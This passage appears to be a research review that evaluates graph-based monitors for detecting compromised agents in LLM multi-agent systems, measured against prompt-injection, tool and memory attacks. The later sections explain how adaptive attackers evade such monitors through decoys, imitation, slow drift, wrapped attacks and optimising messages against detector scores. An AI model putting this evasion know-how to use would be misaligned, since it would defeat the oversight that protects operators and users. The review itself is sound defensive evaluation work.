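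| Agents | Round 0, without and with guard | Round 3, without guard | Round 3, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 and 0 | 25.9 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 and 0 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0 and 0 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| 65 | 9.6 and 6.9 | 50.8 | 11.5 |
| 80 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 22.8 | 2.2 |

The guard stopped most of the spread at every size. The agents also communicated differently than in the main tests, where they took part in a multi-agent debate, but the attack was still prompt injection.

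G-Safeguard was trained on traffic from agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Under memory attacks, it recognised attackers among Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents about as accurately as among GPT-4o-mini agents, and sometimes more accurately. It was less accurate on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents, though most results were above 75%. In teams of role-playing agents, accuracy was above 80%. These percentages are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't define recognition accuracy. If it is the share of agents classified correctly and three of eight agents were attackers, calling every agent harmless would score 62.5%.

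Changing the language model may also alter the traffic less than expected, because attackers on every model had the same instructions and a detector can learn to recognise the behaviour those instructions produce. But a detector does not always transfer to a new model. When Claude agents faced tool attacks, the guard raised the attack success rate. Detecting a new kind of attack was harder than handling a new language model. In the *BlindGuard* test, a G-Safeguard model trained on prompt injection did poorly on memory attacks.

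### From planted attackers to organic failures

Yu and colleagues made the broadest comparison on unfamiliar traffic while developing FGLGuard. They used three collections of organic unsafe episodes, in which no agent is a planted attacker:

| Collection | Training and test episodes | Unsafe share of test set | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 1,600 and 400 | 46% | a language model trained as a safety judge |
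| R-Judge | 455 and 113 | 53% | human annotators |
| AgentDojo | 192 and 47 | 38% | automatic checks of the attacker's goal |

The Agent-SafetyBench experiment used teams of four GPT-5-nano agents in sparse random graphs for up to four rounds. No task appeared in both the training and test sets, so a detector could not score well by remembering tasks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), which compares detectors with and without graphs on records of tool use, recommends the same precaution.

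Yu and colleagues also used two sets of memory attacks with planted attackers. They trained one G-Safeguard model on tool attacks, following its official recipe, and a separate model with the same architecture on each target collection. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five training runs for the trained detectors.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo | Memory attack, CSQA | Memory attack, PoisonRAG |
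|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained on tool attacks | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.331 | 0.287 |
| G-Safeguard, retrained on the target | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 | 0.835 | 0.922 |
| BlindGuard | 0.456 | 0.278 | 0.584 | 0.788 | 0.592 |
| XG-Guard | 0.485 | 0.788 | 0.366 | 0.880 | 0.396 |
| Self-check by a language model | 0.544 | 0.725 | 0.582 | 0.462 | 0.565 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 | 0.883 | 0.944 |

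The off-the-shelf G-Safeguard model had an AUROC of 0.999 on tool attacks like those in its training data. On Agent-SafetyBench it was near chance regardless of the team's size or topology. Its AUROC was between 0.485 and 0.574 in teams of three to eight agents, and between 0.512 and 0.557 in random graphs, chains, trees and stars.

Retraining the same architecture raised the AUROC on all five collections, so Yu and colleagues attribute the lower scores without retraining to the change in traffic, not the network's design. The memory attacks are the most direct evidence for this, because the detector's task there was still to find the planted agent. An AUROC of 0.287 means the attacker scored below a harmless agent in 71% of comparisons. Reversing the scores would give a usable detector, but an operator would need labelled traffic to know that they needed reversing.

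The organic collections differed from the training data in both the traffic and the detection task. The off-the-shelf model was trained to find an agent that passes on a hidden command, but it was tested on whether an episode was unsafe, using only the score of the agent that delivers the final answer. Part of the gain from retraining may come from learning this new definition of harm. The organic results also don't show whether any detector can identify the responsible agent.

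Some of the comparisons are unreliable because the test sets are small. With 47 AgentDojo episodes, an AUROC near 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.08, so FGLGuard's lead of 0.004 over retrained G-Safeguard is too small to show that it is the better detector. Repeating the training five times doesn't reduce this error, because all five runs use the same test episodes. The standard error on Agent-SafetyBench is about 0.03, much smaller than the improvement from 0.512 to 0.695.

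### Why agents that fail together escape notice

BlindGuard and XG-Guard perform poorly on Agent-SafetyBench and AgentDojo. Yu and colleagues say this is because agents in organic unsafe episodes drift together, so no single agent stands out.

If they drift together strongly enough, unsafe episodes can even look safer than harmless ones. Suppose four agents in a harmless episode give varied answers, with a similarity of 0.6 between any two, while four agents in an unsafe episode agree more closely, with a similarity of 0.9. Counting each agent's similarity of 1 to itself, BlindGuard's scores are then:

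$$s_{\text{harmless}} = -\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.6}{4} = -0.70, \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = -\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.9}{4} = -0.925$$

The final agent in the unsafe episode gets the lower risk score, which could explain an AUROC as low as BlindGuard's 0.278 on R-Judge. But XG-Guard reached 0.788 on the same episodes, which is hard to explain if the agents' texts simply became more alike, and Yu and colleagues don't report how similar the texts were.

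The comparison also disadvantages these two detectors because they rank agents within one team, whereas the organic tests compare final agents from different teams. For instance, XG-Guard rescales its scores within each conversation, so a team whose agents are all wrong has the same average sentence-level score as a team whose agents are all right.

That can't explain the PoisonRAG results, where both detectors again had to find planted attackers. XG-Guard's AUROC was 0.396, compared with 0.99 in its own paper, and BlindGuard's was 0.592 instead of 0.83. According to Yu and colleagues, XG-Guard failed because the agents ran on GPT-5-mini, although the attack method was the same. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* also tested XG-Guard on agents running DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B, and claims that one trained model works across topologies and attack types.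 These conflicting results need an independent check.

Yu and colleagues contrast XG-Guard's failure with the results of supervised detectors, which had an AUROC of at least 0.865 on PoisonRAG, but that figure covers only detectors trained on the target traffic. The off-the-shelf G-Safeguard model, which is also supervised, did worse than XG-Guard.

### Retraining without sharing records

A detector that has to learn from each new deployment needs labelled records from it. One organisation may have too few, and its records may contain private prompts and tool outputs. FGLGuard therefore uses federated training, in which each organisation trains a copy of the detector on its own episodes and sends only the learned weights to a server. The server averages the weights and returns the result, and the process repeats 40 times.

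The average gives every domain, or kind of traffic, the same total weight. With D domains, organisation k has the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{D}\cdot\frac{N_k}{\sum_{k'} N_{k'}}$$

where N is the number of agent nodes in an organisation's data and the sum covers the organisations in the same domain. Suppose one domain has two organisations with 300 and 100 nodes, and another has a single organisation with 100. Their weights are 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. Weighting by size alone would give them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

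With four simulated organisations holding similar data, federated FGLGuard scored higher than detectors that each trained on one organisation's share, which averaged 0.666 on Agent-SafetyBench, 0.762 on R-Judge and 0.584 on AgentDojo. FGLGuard also scored higher than G-Safeguard retrained on the pooled data, which is surprising because the pooled data includes everything the separate organisations have. Averaging several models may have reduced overfitting, or FGLGuard's different node features may have helped.

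The advantage shrank when the organisations' data differed sharply. In the extreme case, where half of them had no unsafe episodes, FGLGuard's AUROC was 0.578, compared with 0.509 for separate training and 0.69 to 0.71 for pooled training. Federated training closed only about a third of the gap between separate and pooled training in this case, although Yu and colleagues write that it recovers most of the stability of pooled training.

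They also trained one detector on four domains together: tool attacks, Agent-SafetyBench, R-Judge and AgentDojo. On tool attacks, its AUROC was 0.998 with either federated or pooled training. The organic results were:

| Test domain | Federated, equal weight per domain | Federated, weight by size | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.704 | 0.662 |
| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.798 |
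| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.519 | 0.619 |

Equal weights improved results on the two smaller domains but somewhat worsened them on the largest. Detectors trained on a single domain did poorly on the other three, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66. The joint detector was trained on all four domains, so its results do not show how well it would work on a fifth. Training on three domains and testing on the fourth would have been more informative, but Yu and colleagues do not report such a test.

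### Attacks on running agents

A live test on AgentDojo measured whether detection prevented harm. FGLGuard lowered the targeted attack success rate from 0.401 to 0.230, a relative reduction of 43%. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.33 to 0.46 without the guard, 0.18 to 0.28 with it).

Yu and colleagues trained this guard on AgentDojo episodes, and the test used only one attack template. Guards trained on other traffic barely changed the attack success rate. One, trained on a different domain, had a threshold of 1.0 and never blocked anything. As in the offline tests, the detector helped in the live test when it had been trained on the target's own traffic.

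Without attacks, the share of tasks completed rose from 0.575 to 0.650 with FGLGuard. These shares are consistent with a set of 40 tasks, in which case the difference is three tasks. The increase may be due to chance, particularly since the live test used only one random seed. A guard trained on pooled data lowered the attack success rate to 0.262, but the agents completed only half of the tasks.

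### Changing the agents' language model

Yu and colleagues reran part of the comparison with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, instead of GPT-5-nano:

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5-nano | Agent-SafetyBench, Qwen3-8B | Memory attack, CSQA, GPT-5-nano | Memory attack, CSQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, retrained | 0.695 | 0.580 | 0.835 | 0.708 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.637 | 0.883 | 0.731 |

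FGLGuard still scored higher than the other detector, but both scores fell by between 0.09 and 0.15. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller model's shorter and noisier texts, whose embeddings are harder to separate.

This experiment repeated the whole procedure, apparently including training on the new agents' traffic, so the drop shows that some models' traffic is harder to judge even for a detector trained on it. It doesn't show what happens when an operator upgrades the agents but keeps the old detector, which is more common in practice. Wang and colleagues did test an unchanged detector on other models, but only with planted attackers.

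### How much harmless work the guards block

On harmless general tasks, such as mathematics, science questions and programming, anything a detector blocks is a mistake. The table shows the range of mistaken blocking rates over six benchmarks (three for BlindGuard) and the largest loss in the team's accuracy they caused.

| Guard | Harmless episodes blocked | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
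| FGLGuard | 0% to 5% | 4.2 points |
| BlindGuard | 12% to 30% | 10.7 points |
| Language model as judge | 17% to 54% | 24.4 points |
| Self-check by a language model | 1% to 29% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, a content filter | 0% | none |

A low block rate means little if the detector also misses unsafe episodes. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing here, but its AUROC on Agent-SafetyBench was only 0.574. XG-Guard lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points on the three benchmarks where Yu and colleagues tested it, but it also failed to detect unsafe Agent-SafetyBench episodes.

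FGLGuard's low rate depended on some knowledge of the new traffic, because Yu and colleagues set its threshold using other harmless episodes from the benchmarks. An operator can often collect such episodes, since most traffic is harmless, but must collect new ones when the agents' work changes. Yu and colleagues list the need to calibrate at each deployment as a limitation.

### When unsafe episodes are rare

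Between 38% and 53% of the organic test episodes were unsafe. In ordinary use the share would probably be far lower, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but greatly changes what an alarm means. If π is the share of unsafe episodes, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a guard with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% screens 10,000 episodes, of which 1% are unsafe. It catches 60 of the 100 unsafe episodes and wrongly blocks 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 60 of its 1,050 alarms, or about 6%, are correct. If 46% of the episodes were unsafe, as in the Agent-SafetyBench test set, 84% of the same guard's alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a 1% base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.6%.

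A recall of 60% is optimistic for the organic traffic in these tests, where FGLGuard's AUROC was 0.726. If the risk scores of safe and unsafe episodes were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUROC would correspond to a recall of about 33% at a false-positive rate of 10%, and about 3% of alarms would be correct.

Training is also harder when unsafe episodes are rare. When Yu and colleagues reduced the share of unsafe episodes to 5% and distributed the labels unevenly among the organisations, recall at this false-positive rate was 22%. Giving the few unsafe examples more weight, a common remedy, lowered recall to 1%, because a handful of examples then dominated the training.

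### Tests by other groups

Nobody appears to have independently repeated Yu and colleagues' comparison. They designed FGLGuard, chose the collections and ran the rival detectors themselves. They also simulated the federation, so separate organisations have not yet trained such a detector together. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard with a newer defence that it proposes, so it is not an independent test either.

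Hu, Xie and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Amazon come closer to a replication in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026). They adapted published attacks and graph-based defences to a film recommender in which language-model agents represent both the users and the films. The system had 100 user agents and 50 to 200 film agents, mostly running on Qwen3-235B, and in the main experiments a quarter of each kind were attackers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the original findings transfer only in part. For example, more connections did not always increase the spread of false content among user agents, contrary to what *NetSafe* would suggest. For a detector trained on small teams with similar members, the traffic in such a system would be very different from the training data.

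*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is the widest independent test of detectors on ordinary errors. The researchers built escape-room puzzles from small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every step without a human or a language model. They tested 25 anomaly detectors, including graph-based ones, on 17,180 steps from teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. About a fifth of the steps were wrong.

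The detectors depended heavily on labels, and their performance varied with the agents' language model, possibly because the models make different kinds of errors. DeepSeek-R1 agents made no planning errors but failed more than half of the steps that required them to pick out a clue among distractions. GPT-5.4 agents failed about a third of the planning steps but less than 2% of the clue steps. A detector trained on one model's typical mistakes may therefore have had few examples of another's.

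Ma and colleagues also found that errors that caused later errors were among the hardest to detect. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the errors occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. A detector trained on labels for whole episodes, such as FGLGuard, would learn to treat many of these errors as harmless. None of the errors in the benchmark came from an attacker, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the detectors find compromised agents.

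Song, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GRAD*, found a similar weakness in a graph network that classifies an agent's recorded operations, such as reading a file and then sending an email, rather than messages between agents. When trained and tested on one collection, the network had an AUROC of 0.948, but this fell to 0.503 on a second collection, of attacks split into innocent-looking steps. Training on both collections raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on each. Like the results for FGLGuard, this suggests that the architecture can handle both kinds of traffic if it is trained on both.

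Song and colleagues also tested whether the graph helped on new cases. On the original test of split attacks, GRAD's AUROC was 0.053 higher than that of a model given the same steps as a plain sequence. On attacks and harmless controls built from 47 newly generated scenarios, GRAD's AUROC was 0.060 lower than the sequence model's, with a 95% confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Yu and colleagues' main comparison has no equivalent control, such as a small trained network given the same text embeddings without the graph's arrows, so it can't show how much of FGLGuard's performance on organic episodes comes from the communication graph.

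G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, XG-Guard and FGLGuard appear to have no published tests on language models released in the second half of 2026. Yu and colleagues ran their agents on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, all small models from 2025.

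## What happened when attackers adapted to the detector?

An adaptive attacker knows something about the detector and changes the attack to escape it. Only a few tests of graph-based detectors include such an attacker. BlindGuard remained effective in two tests run by its own developers. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Chen found that G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN did much worse against attacks that stayed close to normal text. Their paper also proposes a rival defence.

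### What the attacker knows

Papers use words such as "unseen", "dynamic" and "adaptive" for tests that demand very different things of a detector:

| Test | What changes | What the attacker knows about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| New type of attack | the test attacks differ from the training attacks | nothing |
| Attack that changes over time | the method, the compromised agents or the topology | usually nothing |
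| Attack written to look normal | the wording of the attacker's messages | the principle, for example that unusual text raises the score |
| Attack optimised against the detector | the messages, in repeated steps guided by the detector | its scores or its weights |

A detector can do badly on a type of attack it wasn't trained on, even if the attacker does nothing to evade it. In the *BlindGuard* tests, memory attacks had an average success rate of 15% against a G-Safeguard model trained only on prompt injection. That was nearly three times their success rate against one trained on memory attacks, though the attackers behaved the same way in both cases.

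An attacker who can see the detector's risk scores can try several messages and keep the one with the lowest score. An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate which change to a message's embedding would lower the score fastest, but must still find a harmful text that roughly matches the changed embedding. An attacker with neither could train a copy of the detector and practise on it, because many of these systems use public text encoders such as Sentence-BERT. None of the attackers in the tests below used the detector's scores or weights.

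TOMA, the attack by Liang and colleagues, uses knowledge of the topology to plan a route through the agents, but it needs no information about any detector. Planned routes succeeded 40% to 78% of the time, while random routes succeeded at most 24% of the time in 89 of 90 configurations.

### A monitor for changing attacks

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against "dynamic" attacks. Here "dynamic" means that the type of attack, the topology and the compromised agents all change during the test, but the attackers don't respond to the defence.

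The monitor isn't a graph neural network, but like PropGuard it gives each agent a separate node in every round. A language model outside the team scores each message by its effect on the receiver: 1 if it contributed to the receiver's next answer, −1 if the two contradict each other, and 0 if it had little effect. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if it agrees with the team's final answer and −1 if it doesn't. The monitor then works backwards through the rounds:

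$$\text{Score}(i) = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j} g_{ij}\,\text{Score}(j)$$

Here i is an agent in one round, j indexes the agents that read its message in the next round, k is the number of those readers, and g is the score of the message. The monitor averages each agent's scores over the rounds. If an agent's average differs from the other agents' averages by a mean of at least 1.5, the monitor flags that agent and blocks its messages.

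Suppose five agents who all read one another answer the quiz question in two rounds. One attacker argues for Venus in both, and the four honest agents start with Mercury. The table compares an attack that persuades nobody with one that persuades three of the four:

| Agent | Score, nobody persuaded | Mean difference from others | Score, three persuaded | Mean difference from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
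| Attacker | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Persuaded agent | – | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unpersuaded agent | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.25 |

The monitor catches attackers whose attacks fail. When an attack succeeds, the attacker and the last honest agent differ from the other agents by the same amount, so no threshold can separate the two. A threshold of 1.5 flags neither. The formula keeps every score between −1 and 1, although Wu and colleagues expect a successful attacker's score to become extremely high. Failed attacks were probably common in their tests, because undefended teams of GPT-4o agents still answered about three quarters of the questions correctly.

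Wu and colleagues tested five attacks on questions from MMLU. One of them, called Modification, imitates other agents' output and makes small changes that alter the meaning, so it belongs with the attacks written to look normal. The table gives the share of attackers detected, in percent, in flat teams of equals and in hierarchies with reviewers:

| Attack and topology | Monitor, flat | Monitor, hierarchy | G-Safeguard, flat | G-Safeguard, hierarchy |
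|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other attacks, fixed | 92 | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Modification, fixed | 95 | 94 | 83 | 81 |
| Four other attacks, changing | 91 | 94 | 85 | 86 |
| Modification, changing | 96 | 94 | 83 | 74 |

Changing conditions lowered G-Safeguard's results by about four points on the four other attacks and left the monitor's almost the same. Imitation usually hurt G-Safeguard more, but G-Safeguard still helped the team. In the fixed topologies, Modification reduced the accuracy of undefended teams to 74% and 76%. Accuracy was 81% and 80% with G-Safeguard, and 90% and 86% with the monitor.

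The modification attack exploits detectors that compare texts by similarity, but the monitor uses a language model to judge agreement instead. The result therefore doesn't show how the monitor would fare against an attacker who knew how it works. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier defence because attackers can deceive its reviewing agent, but their own monitor also depends on a language model that reads the attacker's text, and they report no attack on that model.

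### T-Guard's blocking rate

Liang and colleagues also built T-Guard, a prototype defence against TOMA, and report that it blocks 94.8% of "adaptive and composite attacks". When an agent reads web pages or files, T-Guard checks whether the agent's output matches what it saw. T-Guard then lowers the trust level of agents that a suspicious input could reach, and restricts what low-trust agents may do.

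"Adaptive" here describes how TOMA adjusts its route to the topology. Liang and colleagues did not report a version of TOMA that tries to evade T-Guard. T-Guard also had an advantage because it estimates trust with the same model of spreading contamination that TOMA uses to plan its route.

The blocking rate is simply 100% minus the ASR, so it counts attacks that would have failed anyway. Over 1,000 runs with GPT-4o agents in the Magentic-One framework, the average ASR was 5.2% with T-Guard. Without it, the average for the same five topologies was 48.4%, which would already give a "blocking rate" of 51.6%. T-Guard prevented

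$$\frac{48.4 - 5.2}{48.4} = 89\%$$

of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is still a large effect. Its check on incoming content detected about 94% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless inputs.

### BlindGuard and the decoy

In the first of BlindGuard's two adaptive tests, the attackers know that BlindGuard flags unusual agents, and they collude to exploit this. One compromised agent adds unrelated text to its answer to attract the detector's attention, while the other attackers stay on topic and argue for the false answer. The questions came from CSQA, and the appendix doesn't name the language model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds, in percent, for three of the topologies. DOMINANT, PREM and TAM are general-purpose graph anomaly detectors.

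| Topology | No defence | G-Safeguard | DOMINANT | PREM | TAM | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 31.8 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 19.3 |
| Star | 35.7 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 26.7 | 21.4 | 17.3 |
| Random | 30.8 | 19.7 | 27.8 | 23.0 | 25.1 | 17.6 |

BlindGuard had the lowest ASR in all three. The developers say it beat G-Safeguard because supervised detectors tend to give too much weight to obvious anomalies and miss subtler attackers. They also say BlindGuard had the higher AUROC, but they publish no AUROC figures for this test.

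The ASR barely supports that explanation. Under ordinary prompt injection on CSQA, G-Safeguard found nearly every attacker and the ASR was still about 19%, so the agents' own mistakes probably accounted for most of it. With the decoy, G-Safeguard's ASR was 20%. If the test had 60 episodes with five honest agents each, BlindGuard's lead of one to three points is a difference of two to eight agent outputs out of roughly 300.

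The decoy was also a weak tactic against BlindGuard's settings. In the earlier example with eight agents, the five honest agents scored −5/8 each and the three attackers −3/8 each. If one attacker becomes a decoy with a similarity of 0 to every other agent, the scores are:

$$s_{\text{honest}} = -\tfrac{5}{8}, \qquad s_{\text{attacker}} = -\tfrac{2}{8}, \qquad s_{\text{decoy}} = -\tfrac{1}{8}$$

The two remaining attackers now stand out more, because each has one fewer ally. BlindGuard flags exactly three agents, so one flag goes to the decoy and two are left for the other attackers.

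If BlindGuard could flag only two agents, the decoy would let one attacker escape. The developers tested this two-flag limit without a decoy, using ordinary prompt injection on MMLU, and the average attack success rate was 28%, compared with 22% with three flags. A harder collusion test would combine the decoy with a two-flag limit or an unknown number of attackers.

### BlindGuard and the imitator

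In the second test, the attackers know the correct answer and imitate the reasoning behind it while defending the false one. This should bring their messages closer to those of honest agents. The test used CSQA questions and GPT-4o-mini agents. The table compares it with BlindGuard's ordinary prompt-injection test on the same dataset and model:

| Topology | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, imitation | ASR, ordinary | ASR, imitation |
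|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.80 | 0.77 | 23.7% | 21.4% |
| Tree | 0.75 | 0.76 | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Star | 0.86 | 0.84 | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.78 | 30.0% | 21.3% |

The average AUROC was 0.79 in both cases. Assuming BlindGuard again flagged three of eight agents, it found about 73% of the imitators, almost the same share as in the ordinary test.

The developers conclude that BlindGuard can isolate attackers even when their embeddings are close to normal. But they don't report how close the embeddings were, so the imitation may have barely changed the detector's input. They also don't report the ASR without a defence or any results for other detectors. In random graphs, the ASR fell by almost nine points although detection improved only slightly. The imitators may have been less persuasive, since a message that follows the correct reasoning can remind other agents of the correct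 answer.

A single variant also says little about the worst case. If 𝒜 is the set of attacks available to the attacker and a₁ is the one the experimenters tried, then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(a) \;\ge\; \text{ASR}(a_1)$$

An operator needs an upper limit on the damage, but the test gives only a lower limit. If a share p of all possible variants would escape the detector and experimenters draw variants at random, catching one variant rules out only values of p above 95%, at 95% confidence. To rule out values above 5%, the detector would have to catch 59 variants in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Variants written by one team for one dataset also resemble one another more than random draws would, so even 59 of them would be weaker evidence.

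The BlindGuard paper acknowledges in its appendix that attackers who carefully stay close to normal behaviour may escape detection, and it leaves stronger defences to future work.

### Attacks that stay close to normal text

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier tests made detection too easy. The planted attackers wrote strongly persuasive text, while the honest agents wrote short answers to the question. A detector could separate the two by style alone, and training would not push it to learn a tight boundary around harmless text.

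They support this with a theorem. Let s be a detector's score, with high values for harmless text, and suppose it accepts any text with a score of at least 0. Let every harmless embedding score at least γ, and let the score change by no more than L for each unit of distance between embeddings. A text at distance d from the nearest harmless embedding then scores at least γ − Ld, so the detector must accept it if

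$$d \le \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

For example, with γ = 2 and L = 4, the detector accepts everything within a distance of 0.5 from a harmless text. A detector that classifies harmless text with high confidence has a large γ, so unless L also grows, it accepts malicious text over a wider region.

The theorem doesn't prove that a harmful and persuasive text exists in that region, and the paper gives no measured values of γ or L for G-Safeguard or GUARDIAN. An operator can also shrink the region by raising τ, the minimum score the detector accepts. The guaranteed distance is (γ − τ)/L, so raising τ from 0 to 1.5 in the example reduces it from 0.5 to 0.125. In a graph detector, the score also depends on what neighbouring agents write, which the attacker only partly controls.

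The experiments use three attacks. In Slow Drift, the attacker moves gradually towards the false answer over several rounds. In Benign Wrapper, the attacker puts a short attack inside a mostly harmless message. In Chaos Seeding, the attacker encourages honest agents to disagree, so that normal text becomes more varied and outliers are harder to see.

The paper defines the attacks as optimisation problems in which the attacker tries to mislead as many agents as possible, or spread as much disagreement as possible, while keeping its text within a set distance of harmless text. However, the attacker in the published example is a language model with written instructions. It has information about the principle of the defence, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe it using the detectors' scores or weights.

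The attackers' messages moved closer to normal text. The average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between attackers and honest agents fell from 0.236 for an obvious attack to 0.176 for Slow Drift and 0.156 for Benign Wrapper. With Benign Wrapper, honest agents who disagreed were slightly further from one another (0.162) than from the attacker.

The table gives the team's accuracy on MMLU questions, in percent, with agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the defence proposed in the same paper.

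| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Obvious | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Slow Drift | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

G-Safeguard raised accuracy by 21 points under the obvious attack, but by only 7 under Slow Drift and 4 under Chaos Seeding. Under Benign Wrapper it lowered accuracy by 9 points, perhaps because it cut off honest agents and left the attacker connected. GUARDIAN lowered accuracy under all three new attacks.

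Without a defence, though, the obvious attack did far more damage than any of the stealthier ones. Even against G-Safeguard, an attacker would have gained nothing by switching from the obvious attack to Slow Drift or Chaos Seeding, since the team's accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. Only Benign Wrapper did clearly more damage to the guarded team than the obvious attack.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three language models and three datasets. Averaged over the three new attacks, G-Safeguard raised accuracy in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and GUARDIAN raised it in two. Across all nine, G-Safeguard raised accuracy by a mean of 0.7 points, while GUARDIAN lowered it by 4.4. The largest drop with G-Safeguard was 15 points, for Llama agents on a set of reasoning problems. Zhang and colleagues did not report any test in which G-Safeguard was trained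 on the new attacks. Such training might have helped, since G-Safeguard improved after retraining on new traffic in tests by Yu and colleagues.

The confidence-based defence raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 11 points on average. It measures how uncertain the language model was when it chose each word, and either withholds low-confidence messages or marks them so that readers can discount them. The confidence signal weakened as the false answer spread. Without early pruning, its ability to separate attackers from honest agents fell from 0.83 in round 1 to 0.55 in round 3, on a scale where 0.5 appears to be chance. The embedding-based signal fell from 0.60 to 0.50.

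The comparison favours the new defence because none of the attacks targeted its confidence signal, so the results are better evidence against the older detectors than for the new one. An attacker who knew about the signal might make false messages look confident, and one who controlled the agent's software could report false probabilities.

### Which detectors have faced such attacks

The table lists the tests by what the attacker knew about the detector being tested. For the last four detectors, it lists the attacks used in their main results.

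| Detector | Attack | Who ran the test | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | decoy; imitation | its developers | principle |
| G-Safeguard | decoy | BlindGuard's developers | principle of anomaly detection |
| G-Safeguard | Modification | Wu and colleagues | principle of text similarity |
| G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN | Slow Drift, Benign Wrapper, Chaos Seeding | Zhang and colleagues | principle |
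| Node-evaluation monitor | Modification; changing attacks | its developers | nothing about the monitor |
| T-Guard | TOMA | its developers | nothing |
| XG-Guard | prompt, tool and memory attacks | its developers | nothing |
| INFA-GUARD | prompt, tool and memory attacks | its developers | nothing |
| PropGuard | prompt, tool and memory attacks | its developers | nothing |
| FGLGuard | tool and memory attacks; AgentDojo | its developers | nothing |

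Zhou and colleagues took the attack prompts for INFA-GUARD from *G-Safeguard*. Yan and colleagues used attack families from earlier work for PropGuard, and XG-Guard's main results in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* come from the same kinds of attack. These attacks existed before the detectors, so they could not have been designed to evade them. XG-Guard succeeded on several attack types with a single trained model, which shows that it generalises, but not that it can withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

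The confidence-based defence and the node-evaluation monitor each had the best average results under attack in the paper that introduced it, and BlindGuard outperformed G-Safeguard in a decoy test run by BlindGuard's developers. Researchers with no detector of their own to promote have not yet published a similar comparison of these detectors.

### What a convincing test would report

Earlier graph networks, which classified items such as papers in a citation network, had the same problem. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues re-examined seven popular defences using attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences gave little or no improvement over an undefended network, although they had looked effective in earlier tests with standard attacks.

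The size of that drop may not carry over to agents' messages. An attacker on a citation network can add or remove edges directly and, with the detector's weights, can calculate the effect of each change. An attacker who writes text must find words that both produce a suitable embedding and persuade other agents. But a text attacker can phrase the same false claim in many ways, and each persuaded agent then repeats it in its own words. In both settings, testing a defence with an attack that predates it can make the defence look stronger than it is.

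A convincing test would state what the attacker knows, and would include one attacker with access to the detector's scores and another with its weights. Detectors that depend on a secret may fail when the code or training recipe becomes public. The test would also specify the attacker's budget: how many agents it controls, where they are in the topology, and in how many rounds they can act. Zhang and colleagues report neither team size nor the number of attackers, so their results are hard to compare with results for three attackers among eight agents.

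The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. If 5% of variants escape a detector and the attempts are independent, an attacker with Q attempts finds at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{Q}$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. A test should therefore report the attack success rate (ASR) as a function of the number of attempts, and state whether the attacker sees a score, only the blocking decision, or nothing after each attempt.

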